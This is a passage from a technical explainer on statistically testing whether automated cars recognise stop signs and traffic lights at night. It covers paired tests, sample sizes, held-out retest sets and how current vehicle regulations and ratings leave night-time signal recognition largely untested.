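An exact McNemar test uses only the 20 sites where the day and night results differed, because the 180 sites with the same result both times don't help show whether darkness matters. If darkness made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to fail by day or by night. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 2, in either direction, would then occur by chance only about 4 times in 10,000.

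The car missed 11 per cent of signs at night and 3 per cent by day, a difference of 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 12. Using the same sites for both makes this estimate more precise than using 200 sites by day and 200 others at night, because differences between junctions don't affect the comparison.

This comparison can't show that the car is good enough. If the car had missed 20 signs by day and the same 20 at night, darkness would have made no difference, and the car would still be running one stop sign in ten.

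### An average can hide a failing condition

Suppose the car approaches stop signs 1,200 times at night and misses six. Its observed miss rate is 0.5 per cent, and with this many approaches we can be 95 per cent confident that its average miss rate is below 1 per cent. But all six misses were among the 40 approaches to worn signs covered in dew, so the car missed 15 per cent of the signs in that condition.

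The average also depends on how often the tester chose each condition. Dewy, worn signs made up about 3 per cent of this test. On a route where they make up 10 per cent of approaches in autumn, the same car would miss 1.5 per cent of signs overall and fail.

The European Commission's speed-assistance rule has a gap of this kind. It requires a test drive of 400 kilometres, at least 15 per cent of it in darkness. The system passes if it determines the correct speed limit for 90 per cent of the total distance and 80 per cent of the distance on each of three types of road. The rule sets no separate pass mark for darkness. If the test included the minimum 60 kilometres of night driving, spread evenly over the three types of road, a system could be wrong for 40 of those kilometres and still pass.

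Applying the limit to every condition separately would take more than 172,000 approaches, because the six factors described earlier make 576 combinations and each would need 299 approaches. A workable compromise is to apply the full statistical test at each speed and to a few conditions that the developer expects to be dangerous, such as worn signs with dew. For everything else, the tester looks for clusters of misses. Two misses in the same row of the 16-run table are a reason to drive that combination another 50 times, even if the overall rate is fine. Those extra runs are for finding the fault, so the tester should keep them out of the original score.

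### The order of release checks

The cheapest tests and those that make a failure easy to diagnose should come first. If the detector misses a stop sign in a test of perception alone, the engineers know that perception failed, but if a whole car runs a stop sign on a track, they still have to work out whether the fault was in perception or the policy.

| Check | What it can miss | What should stop the release |
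|---|---|---|
| Perception alone, at night, with the map's signs off | A policy that ignores signs it receives | Failure to meet any limit, at any speed or in any named condition |
| Policy alone, in simulation, with perfect perception | Bad reactions to late or flickering detections | Any missed stop |
| Whole car on a closed track at night | Signs, junctions and traffic that the track doesn't have | Any missed stop, or braking much later than the first two checks predict |
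| Supervised driving on public roads at night | Rare failures, and those the safety driver prevents | Any missed stop, including one the driver prevented |
| Limited release with monitoring | Missed stops that nobody records | Any run red light, or a rate of missed stops above the limit |

The policy check is strict because a policy with perfect information should always stop the car. Simulated runs take little time, so the tester can vary the speed, road layout and traffic over thousands of them, many with no car ahead. If a learned policy fails, the engineer should repeat the run with ordinary daytime detections in case the perfect ones caused the failure. To prepare for the track tests, the tester should then add the dropouts and delays measured in the perception check.

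Track tests can't establish a low miss rate. If passes at the same junction have a correlation of 0.5, three hundred passes at three junctions provide only about as much information as six independent approaches. Track tests should be used to expose problems between the parts, such as a delay in passing the detection to the planner or brakes that respond slowly in the cold. The tester should run them with and without the map's sign entries, and once with a sign that the map doesn't contain.

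On public roads, a cautious safety driver can hide the failures the test is meant to find. At 45 mph, a car making a comfortable stop starts to brake 81 metres before the stop line, so a driver who brakes at 85 metres leaves no evidence of what the car would have done. If the car hasn't started to brake by 60 metres, a driver who reacts in half a second can still stop with firm braking, at about 4 metres per second squared. On a clear road, the developer can therefore tell drivers to wait until about 60 metres, and then replay every intervention to see whether the car would have stopped. If there is cross traffic or anyone on foot, the driver should brake at once and the developer should accept the lost data.

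*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) also recommends driving on public roads only after the car has passed its track tests. The regulation comes from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees many international vehicle standards, and covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises.

The developer can start the release with a few cars on roads it has already tested. If 100 cars each make ten approaches a night, they will take about a month to complete the 29,956 approaches needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, assuming no failures and independent approaches. Because the cars keep passing the same signs, the approaches aren't independent, and the developer will need more than a month. The monitoring has to record every approach to a listed stop sign and whether the car stopped. Counting only crashes or police citations, as in Waymo's reply about its school-bus recall, leaves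 out most of the failures.

For an end-to-end network, the first two checks can't be fully separated. Probes and edited images can partly replace them but give weaker evidence, so the developer needs more track testing and supervised driving.

### Retesting after a repair

After a repair, the developer has to retest the car on approaches that the engineers haven't studied, which means keeping three groups:

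1. A working set, which engineers can examine as much as they like.
2. A regression set, which contains every earlier miss. The repaired car has to pass all of it, but passing earns no credit towards the statistical limit.
3. Several sealed release sets, each at different junctions. The team uses each set once.

If the car fails a release set and engineers look at the failures, they add that set to the working set and use a new one for the next attempt. For the stop signs in the sample specification, planning for three attempts means finding 3,588 approaches in advance. The new set should also include many examples of the condition that caused the failure. After a repair for worn signs with dew, the tester needs 299 approaches to other worn, dewy signs, because a new sample of mostly clean signs would hardly test the repair.

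Repeating the test also raises the chance that a car passes by luck. A car whose miss rate stays at 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, so over five attempts it has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once. To allow five attempts, the developer can require 99 per cent confidence at each, which takes 459 clean approaches instead of 299 and keeps the overall chance at about 5 per cent.

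Which tests the team has to repeat depends on the repair. After changing an exposure setting or retraining a detector, the team has to repeat the perception check, by day as well as at night. After changing a braking threshold, it has to repeat the policy check and count false stops again. Retraining an end-to-end network can change any of its behaviour, so the team should repeat every test.

The paired test can also compare old and new software. Suppose both versions drive to the same sites, and the new one recognises 20 signs that the old one missed but misses six that the old one recognised. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 times in 1,000, so the new version is very probably better. The six new misses still need an explanation before release, particularly if they have something in common.

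### What rules and ratings require

A developer might hope that official approval settles some of this. For stop signs and traffic lights in the dark, it settles very little.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as when a working camera can't pick out a worn sign. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A night test of stop signs would be good evidence for that argument, but the standard doesn't require one or set an acceptable miss rate.

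The European Commission's rule tests sign recognition only for speed limits. In one part of the test, an independent technical service puts up at least three different speed-limit signs that aren't in the car's map. This is a sensible way to check the camera, but recognising three signs out of three shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below 63 per cent. The system has to work "day or night", but the rule doesn't require any of these signs to be tested after dark. Only the 400-kilometre drive has to include darkness.

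UN Regulation 171 comes closer. It requires a system that turns at junctions or performs similar manoeuvres to be designed to respond to traffic lights and stop signs. UNECE uses the words "designed to" for requirements that an authority can check more easily from the design than from performance. The requirement is in a part of the regulation about manoeuvres such as turns, so it isn't clear that it covers a car driving straight across a junction. In a separate declaration, the maker states how the system handles various road features, and one option is to state that it can't respond to traffic lights.

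None of the regulation's track tests involves a stop sign or a traffic light. They use other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and only one mentions night, as an example of varied visibility for a pedestrian crossing at a junction. Signs and signals come up in the public-road drive. The authority chooses the route and has to cover different times of day and levels of light, "according to the system boundaries". A system that its maker has approved for night use should therefore encounter some signals in the dark, but UNECE doesn't specify how many or set a pass rate.

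The track tests are also short. The car has to succeed twice, and if it fails one of the first two runs, it gets a third. A system that works only half the time would pass half the time. The maker must also meet a stronger requirement by documenting success in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests, but the same standard for stop signs would allow the car to miss one in ten.

After approval, makers have to report crashes in which someone needed medical help or a device such as an airbag deployed, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. Running a stop sign at an empty junction causes no such crash, and makers don't have to include missed signs in their yearly reports. The United Nations (2025) announced amendments that became binding in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), they cover manoeuvres that the system starts by itself and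 let some systems skip reminders to hold the wheel. Both changes give the software more to do, so its recognition of signals matters more.

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted new rules for cars that drive without supervision, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of Regulation 185 and a companion technical regulation for countries with a different approval system. Both rely on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the companion text as requiring simulation, track and real-world tests, followed by monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the March draft required makers to define the conditions in which the system can drive, including the lighting.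 A maker that includes darkness should therefore have to justify it, but the maker largely decides how. An authority could ask for the sample size, the number of different signs and the results for each condition, and a maker with a weak safety case would probably have trouble supplying them.

The US standard FMVSS 127 requires new light vehicles to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians, and its tests include pedestrians after dark. In its original proposal, NHTSA listed performance in darkness among its key findings and described research tests with and without overhead lighting. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made small changes to the standard. The standard's tests don't include signs or signals, so a car could pass all of them without being able to recognise a stop sign.

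Euro NCAP's assistance rating includes some night driving, but that part scores the display of speed limits. China published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance in September 2025. A maker who wants to rely on it should check whether the final text requires testing with signals at night, since UN Regulation 171 includes a duty to respond to traffic lights but no test of this in the dark.

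| Rule or rating | Are stop signs or traffic lights tested in the dark? |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No set test; the developer chooses its own |
| EU speed-assistance rule | No; speed-limit signs only, with no pass mark for darkness |
| UN Regulation 171 | Possibly, on the public-road drive; no track test and no set number |
| New UN rules on automated driving | Only as far as the maker's safety case and the authority require |
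| FMVSS 127 | No; pedestrians only |
| Euro NCAP's speed-limit score | No; speed-limit signs only, with day and night combined |

The easiest way to narrow this gap may be to add a stop sign to the US darkness tests. The testers already have a dark track, a car at a controlled speed and instruments that record its braking. A few runs with a new sign and a few with a worn one would catch a car that consistently drives through stop signs at night, though they would be too few to establish a low miss rate.
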